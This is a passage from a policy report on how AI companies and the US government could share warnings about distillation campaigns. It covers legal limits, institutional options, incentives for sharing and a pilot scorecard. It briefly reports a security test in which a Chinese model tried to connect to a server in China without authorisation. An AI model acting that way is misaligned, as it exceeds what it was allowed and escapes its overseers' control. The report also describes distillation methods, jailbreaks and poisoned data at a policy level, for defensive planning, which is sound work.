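The open-meeting rules apply to groups that give the government collective advice, and generally not to people who meet only to exchange facts. Even without CIPAC's exemption from those rules, AI companies could therefore still tell CISA about a distillation method. But the rules would apply if officials regularly convened the companies to agree on recommendations, such as which Chinese companies to sanction. The exemption did not protect CIPAC's members from antitrust law, so CIPAC's replacement probably will not either.

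AI companies should also check that they can join the new body. CIPAC was organised around the official critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. Some developers might qualify through the information technology sector, but a router or a small start-up might not.

### The likely position for each kind of information

The table assumes that the 2015 Act is in force and that the customers are in the United States.

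| Information | Recipient | Likely legal position | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card or network address linked to fake accounts | Another AI company | Allowed by the Stored Communications Act; low antitrust risk if nothing commercial goes with it | A business review letter; clear contract terms |
| The same card or address | A federal agency | Barred unless an exception or the 2015 Act applies | A definition in the 2015 Act that covers distillation |
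| Full prompts and answers | Another AI company | Barred without consent, unless the sender needs to disclose them to protect its own rights | Consent in the terms of service |
| Scrambled prompts, or a description of the task | Another AI company | Unclear, because they may count as contents | A court ruling or new legislation |
| A method of extracting hidden reasoning, without customer data | Companies or a federal agency | Probably protected by the 2015 Act | Long-term renewal of the Act |
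| Prompts sent through a cloud provider | The model's developer | Often barred by the cloud provider's contract, even if a statute allows it | New contract terms |
| Prices, release plans or general customer lists | Another AI company | High antitrust risk, and outside the 2015 Act's exemption | Nothing; members should not share them |
| An agreement that all members will ban a customer | Members of the centre | High risk of an unlawful boycott | A rule that each company decides for itself |
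| Joint policy advice | Federal officials | May have to be given in public | A working replacement for CIPAC that admits AI companies |

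## Choosing who runs the centre and what government contributes

Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI could exchange warnings about the hypothetical banking-software campaign through the Frontier Model Forum. All three belong to the Forum, whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks from the most capable AI models. Anyone planning an AI centre has to decide whether to build on the Forum or start a new organisation, and which jobs to give the government.

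### What the Forum's members share

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to get into a model without authorisation or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and the indicators they leave;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyber attack.

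Distillation through fake accounts fits the second kind, because the distiller has no authorisation to use the model. Distillation by a customer using their own name fits less well, and the 2015 Act has much the same gap.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, OpenAI could use Anthropic's description of a distiller's prompts to improve its own detector, but not to train a better coding model. Closing a customer's account is not on the list. Members could argue that "incident response" covers it, but the US rules for banks list this use explicitly. The Forum should do the same if its members are going to warn each other about customers.

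The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from a researcher or an attacker. The update did not mention distillation, but the Forum published a brief on it a week later. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to detect distillation. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI has since said that it shared information about the July campaign with the Forum.

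Outsiders know very little about how well this works. The Forum has not published how many warnings its members have exchanged, how long they took, or any case in which one company's warning led another to a distiller. In May 2026 it called the first year's results "promising" and said the agreement had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it described none of them. It promised more updates, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no new one on sharing by September. The Forum has good reason to keep its methods from distillers, but that does not explain why it withholds simple totals, which other sharing programmes publish.

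### Who is missing from the Forum

The Forum had six members in June 2026 and does not appear to have gained any since. It announced when Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and its list of news and publications up to September 2026 has no similar announcement. Later in 2026, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* included statements from five of the six members and none from a new one.

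The most important absence is xAI, which makes the Grok models. Its website now uses the name SpaceXSI (*Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network*, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI include Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled. If Anthropic and OpenAI closed a distiller's accounts, the distiller could switch to Grok, and SpaceXSI would not have received the warning.

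SpaceXSI could take part without becoming a full member. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, calls the sharing arrangement a "side agreement" in his congressional testimony (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but it has not announced that this trial has begun.

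### What the federal government has started

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the job of creating an AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's main point of contact with AI companies. The centre would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. It might warn hospitals about autonomous malware, or power companies about a flaw in a model they use. Distillation mainly harms AI developers, so it could easily become a minor part of this work.

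In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was moving through the agencies, but he had no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he wanted the right balance between government and industry leadership and did not want to copy what companies already had. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he also hoped to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need for "a separate, parallel group" later, though the Forum's agreement was by then ten months old.

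CNAS still described the AI-ISAC as a proposal in June, and the administration does not appear to have opened it since. Other parts of the government have started projects that overlap with it.

In April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, which committed the government to sharing information with US AI companies. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. CNAS describes the bill as a way to identify, punish and deter distillers. Investigations under the bill might produce names that a centre could use, but they would not give companies a channel for daily warnings.

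President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI security led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find. AI developers and providers of essential services will share these vulnerabilities and coordinate their responses, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Forms AI Cybersecurity Alliance To Protect Critical Infrastructure From Emerging Threats* (2026). Gold Eagle also includes open-source software partners. The White House leads it with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, CDO Magazine reports. It covers a flaw in a hospital's file-transfer software, but not signs of distillation such as a payment card shared by 60 Claude accounts.

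Then in October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's 120-day clock started on 15 October and runs out in mid-February 2027.

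On 12 November the task force discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It also considered how to encourage infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

Michael's system is mostly for incident reporting, and distillation warnings should stay out of it. The task force's leaders have told AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". That is fair when a company's own AI agent has broken into somebody else's computers, and Reuters notes that companies disclosed some of these cases weeks or months late. But a company that warns others about distillation is usually the victim, and it would share less if its warnings went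 to officials looking for failures.

CISA's role is unclear. The agency was absent when Trump announced the task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. In a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators have since urged Clayton to bring in CISA, the standards agency NIST and open-source developers. The AI-ISAC still officially belongs to Homeland Security, but intelligence and defence officials now lead much of the government's work on AI security.

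### The case for the Forum

The Forum's main advantage is that it already exists. Meserole told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He wanted officials to improve the channels companies already use, including direct contacts with CAISI, and to focus on useful signals rather than volume.

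Meserole has an obvious interest because he runs one of the channels he was recommending, but the dates support his point about speed. The Forum's members were exchanging information on distillation about a year after signing their agreement, whereas more than 16 months after the Action Plan, the AI-ISAC has apparently not opened.

The Forum also has a legal advantage. Under the Stored Communications Act, Anthropic can give a suspicious payment card number to another company much more easily than to a federal agency. A private host is therefore well suited to handling the details that are most useful for linking accounts at different companies.

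The Forum is weakest on independence. Its members fund it, and start-ups that compete with them may worry about being excluded. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but that does not determine who reviews a disputed warning.

Money should not be a serious obstacle for six of the world's richest AI companies. Keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff need holidays. FS-ISAC spends roughly $190,000 per employee on salaries and benefits, so five analysts would cost a little under $1 million a year.

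### The case for a federal AI-ISAC

A federal centre could invite everyone. SpaceXSI might join even if it did not want to join its rivals' organisation, and a start-up might prefer a government host to a group of larger competitors. The government could also make membership free and pass warnings to banks and hospitals, which the Forum does not serve.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would strengthen this case. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for this designation, with CISA as the lead agency. The change would give AI companies access to a range of federal services and tools. It would also settle which agency is responsible, which the task force has made less clear.

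However, CISA may not have enough staff. Cybersecurity Dive described its ranks as "depleted" in February 2026, while the agency was working on a hiring initiative. Its automated feed had suffered from a lack of staff even before these losses. An AI-ISAC would need analysts who understand how models work, and CISA would have to compete for them with the companies it was trying to help. Federal money is also unreliable, as the MS-ISAC's members discovered.

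Trust may be harder to fix. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic did not restore access until 30 June. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the cause was a narrow jailbreak. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. Whoever was right, a developer that finds a weakness in its own model now has to consider whether telling officials could lead to a similar shutdown and lost sales.

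The Forum's new rating framework might prevent some of these disputes. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If officials and developers both used the scores, they would at least have a common basis for deciding whether a jailbreak was serious. But the framework is a first version, and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

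### The case for pairing the two

CNAS wants both an industry forum and an AI-ISAC. Developers, cloud providers and routing services would exchange signs of distillation in real time through the forum, probably the Frontier Model Forum. The AI-ISAC would be the wider hub where government and industry exchange intelligence on all kinds of AI security threats. CAISI would publish advice for smaller companies.

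This arrangement gives each body the work it can do quickly. In the banking-software example, Anthropic would send the scrambled card number and wording to other companies through the Forum. It could send the AI-ISAC a short description of the method, such as "thousands of new personal accounts converting old banking code, with similar requests arriving through a cloud and a router". This description would contain no customer's details but would be enough for federal analysts to recognise a pattern they had seen elsewhere.

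Each body might wrongly assume that the other has sent the warning. With Gold Eagle and Michael's reporting system, a company might already have four places to report an attack. The bodies would need a written rule that sends each kind of information to one place, such as reports of distillation to the Forum and software flaws to Gold Eagle. The sender should also decide whether the Forum may pass a warning to the government, as FS-ISAC's members do.

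### The case for a fusion centre

A fusion centre brings together analysts and information from several organisations to work on the same threat. Hersman proposes one for AI threats because neither AI companies nor the government can understand the most dangerous threats alone. The companies can see what people ask their models to do. The government knows more about which hostile states and groups are trying to obtain dangerous capabilities, but much of that knowledge is classified.

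Hersman's case is strongest for biological weapons. Cyber attacks are common, and defenders have shared unclassified information about them for years. But attempts to misuse AI in biology are rare, and companies and government have no established way to discuss them. Hersman would rather set one up now than during the next crisis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has similarly proposed a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

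Distillation is different because companies see many attempts, hold most of the evidence in their own records, and need to exchange it within hours. A centre that depended on cleared staff and secure rooms would exchange evidence slowly and leave out most small developers. Some foreign customers would also object if an AI company sent records about them to a body close to US intelligence. Hersman acknowledges that trust between the government and AI companies is low, and argues that this makes closer contact more necessary. That may be true for biological threats, but companies can do most of the work against distillation without closer contact with the government.

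### Comparing the four

| | Industry forum | Federal AI-ISAC | Pairing | Fusion centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Already running | Not yet open; customer records may need legal review | Fast between companies, slower with government | Slow to set up; clearances take time |
| Trust | Good among six members, uncertain among start-ups | Weakened by the June 2026 takedown | Good if senders control what reaches government | Hardest to build |
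| Coverage | No SpaceXSI or routers | Potentially every developer and sector | Widest | Few companies, but the best view of foreign states |
| Independence | Depends on the largest developers | Free of developers, but exposed to political change | Each body gives companies an alternative to the other | Free of developers, but close to intelligence agencies |
| Staffing | Members can pay | CISA is short of people | Needs two teams | Needs scarce cleared specialists |

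The pairing is the best choice in principle, but its two halves can start at different times. The Forum could widen its agreement, write rules for distillation warnings and hire a small independent staff now. It can connect to the AI-ISAC if that opens later, and the companies will still have a working centre if it never does. Waiting for the federal half would give distillers more time and bring the companies little benefit, since they already hold most of the evidence.

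*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also handled distillation warnings, companies would hesitate to reveal weaknesses to it, because it could fault them for poor security. FS-ISAC keeps bank supervisors out of its members' channels for the same reason.

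### What only government can add

In the banking-software example, the three companies could work out that one distiller was probably behind most of the accounts, but they might never find out who it was. CNAS suggests that the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, could help by identifying the organisation behind anonymous credentials and any ties to a state, mapping the servers and businesses that transfer stations depend on, and noticing when campaigns against different companies seem to be coordinated.

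Some of this information is not especially secret. A House committee found that two large transfer stations, CloseAI and BianXie AI, send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. The US telecommunications regulator had revoked both carriers' authority to operate in the country by 2022. A company investigating a reseller could use the committee's finding without seeing a classified document.

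Companies can also identify some attackers themselves, as Anthropic says it did with DeepSeek's researchers. Microsoft's 2024 lawsuit over stolen credentials named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. The government can also be slower than companies. The three agencies' advisory came seven months after Anthropic accused three of the same companies.

A centre therefore does not need government attribution for its daily work. Attribution is more useful when a distiller returns months later with new payment cards and prompts, because knowing its servers or suppliers could connect the old campaign to the new one. It also matters when officials consider imposing sanctions or bringing criminal charges, which a private centre cannot do.

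Government can also offer legal protection, which would make the biggest difference to what companies can share. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on export controls as well as antitrust. US export rules can apply to technical knowledge, and sharing it with a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States. The rules are unlikely to restrict sharing a payment card number, but they might restrict sharing a detailed account of how to extract a model's hidden reasoning. Even the present members need guidance on export controls, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Government funding is less important, at least while the largest companies are willing to pay.

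### How classified information could reach companies

CNAS wants the government to copy the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which exchanges threat intelligence with defence contractors, mostly in unclassified form. That suits AI companies, because few have the cleared staff or secure facilities to handle classified information.

Suppose the NSA learns from a secret source that a reseller in Hong Kong is buying Claude and GPT accounts for a Chinese developer. The NSA could remove anything that might reveal the source, then send Anthropic and OpenAI the reseller's server addresses, the dates the reseller used them and how confident the agency is in the information. The companies would then search their own logs, and would not need to know whether the NSA had intercepted a message or recruited an employee.

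The companies should still find their own evidence before they close an account, because they cannot question the NSA's source. Otherwise, if a customer appealed, nobody at the company could explain the accusation.

Some intelligence would make no sense once the NSA had removed the secret parts. To share it, CNAS proposes security clearances for a few people who work on misuse and threat intelligence at the main developers and cloud providers. The government took months to brief bank executives this way during the attacks of 2012 and 2013, so it should clear these employees before a crisis. But they may not be able to share what they learn with the engineers who write their company's filters. CISA's decision to close its own classified programme for companies is another reason to use clearances sparingly.

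The NSA already has a specialist AI team. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the team promotes the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The NSA would have to expand that role to help developers protect models they sell to the public.

Information could flow mainly from the NSA to the companies. CNAS says any such programme should operate under existing oversight rules to keep intelligence and commercial work separate. The rule that senders decide what reaches the government should also apply to the NSA. Foreign businesses that use Claude or GPT would want that rule in writing.

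### Who else has to join

SpaceXSI should come first because it is the only leading US developer that CNAS names as missing from the Forum. It could sign the sharing agreement while the Forum considers it for full membership.

The three large cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, already belong to the Forum, but that does not guarantee that the right people see a warning. CNAS notes that a cloud provider's security, misuse and commercial teams may each have part of the relevant information. Each company should name a security team that can search the cloud service and act on what it finds. Sales teams should not see the warnings.

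Routers need to take part too, because only they can identify which customer sent a request. The Frontier Model Forum requires members to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to its *Membership* page. A router such as OpenRouter, which does not host models itself, would probably not qualify. CNAS therefore suggests that the Forum let routers participate specifically to combat distillation.

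A router needs much less information than a developer does. In the banking-software example, the router could tell OpenAI whether one customer sent the requests without seeing Anthropic's card number or anybody's detection methods. That would be more useful than what routers offer now. OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to models whose developers permit distillation, but the setting is optional, so a distiller will leave it off.

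Smaller US developers have different needs. CNAS mentions World Labs and Chai Discovery, specialised developers that distillers may target but that may lack strong defences. CAISI could advise such companies on checking business customers, limiting request rates and spotting unusual activity. These developers should also have a say in how the centre defines distillation, because they could be accused of it.

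CNAS would limit the industry forum to companies based in the United States. That makes sense for information from the NSA and keeps the law simpler at first. But transfer stations can resell any developer's model, and a distiller that loses access to US models may try Cohere in Canada or Mistral in France. Both companies might also notice resellers that US developers have missed. US officials already use a foreign developer's findings. The senators who wrote to Clayton cited a security test in which Cohere's researchers reported that a Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation.

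The centre could begin by exchanging descriptions of methods and lists of transfer stations' servers with developers in allied countries. It could add customers' payment cards and email addresses once lawyers had settled questions about export control and European privacy law. Developers whose models anyone can download need these warnings less, because a distiller can run such a model on its own computers without opening an account.

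## Keeping members contributing and judging the results

A company can join a centre, get its lawyers' approval and still share no information. At Anthropic, the analysts who could report a distillation campaign to OpenAI are probably the same people trying to stop it. They would have to scramble the indicators, rule out innocent explanations and answer follow-up questions, and most of that work would protect another company's model.

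A warning also embarrasses the company that shares it, because it shows competitors how many fake accounts got past the company's checks. The news may also spread beyond those competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, describe two cases involving CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems. A hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, accusing it of passing the company's findings to potential competitors.

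Companies also worry about regulators, because the dates in a warning show how long the sender took to notice the campaign. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. When AI companies asked for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sharing warnings about distillers is different from agreeing to slow development, but a cautious executive might not want to risk regulators treating the two alike.

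A warning also helps the sender's rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for many of the same customers, so if Anthropic's warning helps OpenAI keep distillers away from GPT, it protects a product that takes sales from Claude.

Companies in other industries have been just as reluctant. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10 per cent said their company told an ISAC, although many industries had only just set one up.

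### Why companies share too little

Gordon and colleagues model two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. Each wants to minimise its total cost:

P(x, θy) × L + x

Here x is the company's own spending and y is the other company's. The other company shares a fraction θ of what it learns. L is the loss from a breach, and P is the probability of a breach, which falls as the company spends more or receives more information.

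Suppose two companies would each spend $12 million on security if they worked alone, and that a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of a company's own spending. If a centre makes both companies share half of what they learn, each can spend $8 million and be just as safe, because it receives $4 million worth of information from the other. Gordon and colleagues prove that enforced sharing lowers each company's total cost, as long as enforcement is free.

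But suppose one company stops sharing. Its partner now receives nothing and has to spend $12 million again. Half of that spending still benefits the first company, which needs to spend only $6 million, $2 million less than when both shared. If the partner then stops sharing too, both have to spend $12 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies free to choose will share nothing, even though sending information costs nothing in their model.

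Enforced sharing can also leave a company slightly less safe. In one of their examples, a company that receives information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The company is still better off because its total cost falls by about 7 per cent, but an AI centre should watch for members that neglect their own detectors because they expect warnings from others.

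To stop free-riding, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other members' actual losses, minus the losses those members would expect if everyone shared information fully. A company that withheld a warning would then pay for some of the damage. This would be hard to do for distillation, because nobody can say how much a copied answer cost the company that sold it.

Gordon and colleagues leave out any effect of one company's breach on the other's profits. They acknowledge that a company which profits from a rival's breach has a further reason not to share. Gal-Or and Ghose examine that competition directly. Their two companies first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. For each company, these choices shift demand as follows:

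change in demand = t − βr + δrs − g

The company spends t on security, which reassures customers. Its rival spends r, which draws some customers away, and β measures how many. The rival shares a fraction s of its information, and δ measures how much this increases customers' confidence in the company. The last term, g, is the business the company loses if its own reports leak.

In this model a company can gain by helping its rival, because the rival then sells more and raises its prices, which lets the company charge more too. This matters most when customers can easily switch between the two products, so Gal-Or and Ghose predict more sharing in more competitive industries. They also predict more sharing by larger companies. Prices rise, but customers and companies together are better off than without sharing.

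These results depend on δ being positive. If cooperation doesn't raise customers' confidence, neither company shares anything. Free-riding can also return when security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's cost per sale, and the rival may cut its prices.

### Six members, one report each

Suppose a centre has six members, and each has one report it could send this month. When a member sends its report, it loses 2 units of value in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other five members gains 1. The group therefore gains 3 overall from each report, but the sender is worse off.

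The table shows one member's result for the month. In the last column, the centre gives nothing to members that do not report.

| Other members that report | Result if it reports | Result if it stays silent but has access | Result if it stays silent and loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

With open access, each member does better by 2 if it stays silent, whatever the others do. If all six stay silent, each gets 0 instead of 3. Most participants in CISA's automated feed, which required no contributions, sent nothing.

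If access depends on reporting, a member with five other contributors gets 3 if it reports and 0 if it doesn't, so it reports. But the rule works only if at least three others contribute. A new centre with no reports to offer could stay empty because nobody wants to go first. At least four founders should therefore commit to reporting at the same time. Gal-Or and Ghose's model offers some support for an early commitment, because companies in it share more when one commits first and the other follows.

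A contribution rule can also lead members to submit worthless reports. If a member can satisfy the rule by copying an address from a public list, at a cost of 0.1, it gets 4.9 instead of 3. If checking a worthless report costs each recipient 0.2 and all six members send one, each loses 1.1 and would be better off without a centre. The Forum calls such material "low-value noise", meaning information without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient.

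Members are most likely to send junk if the centre gives credit for each report as soon as it arrives. The Cyber Threat Alliance scores submissions for speed and context, which helps, but an AI centre could also wait to give credit until recipients say whether a warning was useful. It should not punish every mistake, or members will hold back early signs they are unsure about. A sender that honestly labels its confidence as low should not be penalised if the suspicion proves wrong.

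Some members will also see fewer attacks than others. They could earn credit by promptly searching their logs and reporting back, even if they find nothing. If a member still contributes too little, the centre should withhold research and early drafts but keep sending urgent warnings. If it stopped the warnings too, distillers could move to the company that no longer receives them.

Replies can make reporting worthwhile even without a rule. If Anthropic sends a card number and OpenAI replies that it found 40 matching accounts, Anthropic learns that the campaign is larger than it thought. If each of the five replies is worth 0.5 to the sender, their total value is 2.5, which exceeds the burden of 2 from making the report. The centre can also make reporting easier with a short template and standing legal permission.

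### How well AI companies fit the models

Both papers model two companies making a single set of choices, whereas the Forum's six members deal with each other every month. In the example, a silent member gains 2 this month. But if the others respond by withholding their reports next month, it loses the 3 it would otherwise have earned. A small group can sustain sharing this way if its members notice who is withholding reports.

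The losses from distillation are large enough to justify the work. US authorities estimate that it costs American AI companies billions of dollars in revenue each year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Even if the loss were only $1 billion a year, a centre that spent $1 million a year on analysts would pay for itself by preventing 0.1 per cent of the loss.

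The companies also face the same opponents. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, each of the six Chinese companies they accuse used models from at least two US developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillers switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them, so a campaign that Anthropic stops may soon reach another company. But the agencies add that distillers want the best features of each model. A warning that a distiller is copying Claude's coding skills may be less useful to a company whose model that distiller uses mainly for images.

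Whether a developer gains from a rival's loss is harder to judge. If Moonshot copies Claude's coding skills, Anthropic loses part of its lead over OpenAI as well as over Moonshot. OpenAI may also prefer distillers to direct their efforts at Claude. Suppose each member in the example loses 0.3 for every rival it helps. If everyone reports, each member's gain falls from 3 to 1.5, and a member needs four other contributors instead of three for reporting to be worthwhile.

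However, a cheap copy of Claude also competes with GPT, so OpenAI has some reason to help Anthropic prevent one. This shared interest matters because customer confidence, the incentive Gal-Or and Ghose rely on, is probably weak here. A bank's customers want it to keep thieves out, but a business that uses Claude loses nothing directly when someone copies Claude's answers. Security costs may also encourage free-riding, since a filter that checks every prompt costs more to run as traffic grows.

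OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already begun exchanging information on distillation voluntarily, Bloomberg reported, so the prediction that companies will share nothing is too pessimistic. The models are more useful as a warning that members will share less than would be best for the group, particularly when a report takes a lot of work to write or gives a competitor an advantage.

### A scorecard

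The centre could judge its work by six measures. The thresholds below are starting guesses, which a pilot should correct.

| Measure | How to measure it | Bad reading | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first sighting to the last member's block | Count the hours from when the sender identifies a campaign until every member has blocked it, chosen another response or found nothing | A median above 24 hours | Slow approval, or alerts that nobody reads |
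| Share of indicators new to the recipient | Each recipient's software compares new indicators with those it already has | Below 20% | Members send old or public material, or sit on their own findings |
| Share acted on | Recipients record whether a warning led to a search, closer monitoring, an identity check or a block | Below 50% | Too little context, the wrong recipients or too few staff |
| False-positive rate | Reviewers investigate a random sample of the accounts that members restricted because of a warning | Above 5% | Members rely on one kind of sign, or repeat each other's mistakes |
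| Spread of contributions | Calculate each member's share of the warnings that recipients found useful | One member sends more than half | Free-riding, or attacks concentrated on one company |
| Feedback returned | Count the replies that senders receive within a week, as a share of those they should receive | Below 70% | Replying takes too long, or recipients fear revealing too much |

The scorecard leaves out the number of warnings, because members can increase it without helping anyone.

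The time limit reflects how quickly distillers can move. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If a warning takes two days to reach the last member, the campaign may already have changed.

The centre should time its warnings from when an analyst identifies the campaign, and record separately how long the campaign had been running by then. OpenAI traced the earliest activity in the July campaign to the first week of the month, three to four weeks before it fully disrupted the campaign. If warnings were timed from the earliest trace, a centre could look slow even if it sent them within minutes of identification, because the total would include slow detection at the company that first saw the attack, which better sharing would not fix.

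A member can act on a warning without blocking the account. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which makes the answers less useful for training while the account stays open. A member that does this should tell the centre, so that nobody records the open account as a failure.

If recipients already know most of the indicators they receive, the centre should ask when they learned them. For example, Google might receive a card number from Anthropic that its own analysts had flagged two weeks earlier. Google may have had a good reason for not sharing it, such as an unfinished investigation, but if this happens repeatedly, Google is probably free-riding. The same check helps to distinguish a member that withholds warnings from one that distillers don't target.

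The false-positive rate on the scorecard is the share of restricted accounts that were legitimate, so it is not comparable with the much lower rate that Radar Digital gives for Anthropic's filters. The rate is also uncertain when the sample is small. If reviewers check 20 accounts and find no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. They would need to check about 300 accounts without finding a mistake to be equally sure that the rate was below 1 per cent.

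The centre should interpret the measures together. If most indicators are new but members act on few of them, the warnings probably lack context or concern models that the recipients do not sell. If members act within minutes but many of the accounts turn out to be legitimate, the members are probably blocking customers automatically. If members reply often but never find a match, distillers might be using different cards at each company, so the centre should try sharing patterns of prompts instead.

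A centre can score well on all six measures while distillers still collect most of what they want. Members should therefore also estimate how many answers each campaign collected from them before and after the warning. Anthropic has made a similar estimate for its own defences. Before crediting the centre with any reduction, a member would have to separate the effect of the warning from that of its own filters. It could do this by recording whether its filters had already flagged the accounts that the warning helped it find.

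### Starting with a pilot

Members could begin by testing indicators from campaigns that have already ended. Anthropic might send the others a scrambled card number and a pattern of wording from one of these campaigns, and they would search whatever logs they still had, without having to close any accounts. If several tests produced no matches, the companies would know before spending money on a centre that they needed different indicators.

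The next step would be a six-month pilot with four members, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, run through the Forum. In the six-member example, four is the smallest group for which the contribution rule is worthwhile. The pilot could cover only payment cards and prompt patterns, with a person reviewing every match. In the first month, members would only search and reply, so they could learn how often the warnings were wrong before any customer lost an account.

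Before the pilot starts, members should write down what would count as success and set a date for the review. CISA was still promising to evaluate its automated feed nearly a decade after launching it. Someone who works for neither the centre nor a member should do the review and have access to a sample of the evidence. The centre should then publish the totals, which would also help answer any suspicion that the companies are using the centre to keep out competitors.

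If the results are good, the centre should expand one step at a time. It might add SpaceXSI first, then a router, and only later network addresses or automatic blocking. Adding several members and a new kind of indicator in the same month would make it hard to tell which caused a rise in false positives.

Mixed results would justify one more pilot of three to six months, with a fix for the specific problem. If members were slow, they could agree on standing permissions. If one company sent nearly everything, the centre could enforce the contribution rule or make reports easier to write. If there were very few warnings, the pilot might just have fallen in a quiet period, so members could extend it before deciding.

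The centre should close if warnings in a second pilot again almost never reveal accounts the recipients had missed, or if members still refuse to contribute. It should then delete the shared indicators, and members should lift any restrictions they can't justify from their own evidence. Members' analysts could still call each other about a serious campaign.

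## What a centre cannot stop

Suppose a centre worked perfectly, with every member reporting each campaign within an hour, every recipient acting on the warning, and nobody closing an honest customer's account. A distiller could still obtain plenty of Claude's and GPT's answers from people who have done nothing to suggest distillation.

### Answers from other sources

A distiller can buy logs of other people's conversations. Transfer stations, the grey-market resellers, serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China as well as AI companies. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), customers pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, partly because resellers sell logs of customers' requests and the answers they receive to Chinese model makers.

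A student in Shanghai who asks Claude through a reseller to fix a homework program sends the same kind of prompt as any other student. Anthropic might catch the reseller for breaking its regional rules, but nothing in the request shows that someone will later train a model on the answer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but calls purchased conversations "an elusive vector".

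Purchased logs have drawbacks for the distiller, who cannot choose the questions. Uren adds that some resellers charge for a leading model while secretly using a cheaper one, so a batch of answers sold as Claude's may come partly from a weaker model.

A distiller can avoid both problems by running the reseller. Anthropic (2026) describes a proxy service that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the service to collect the exchanges.

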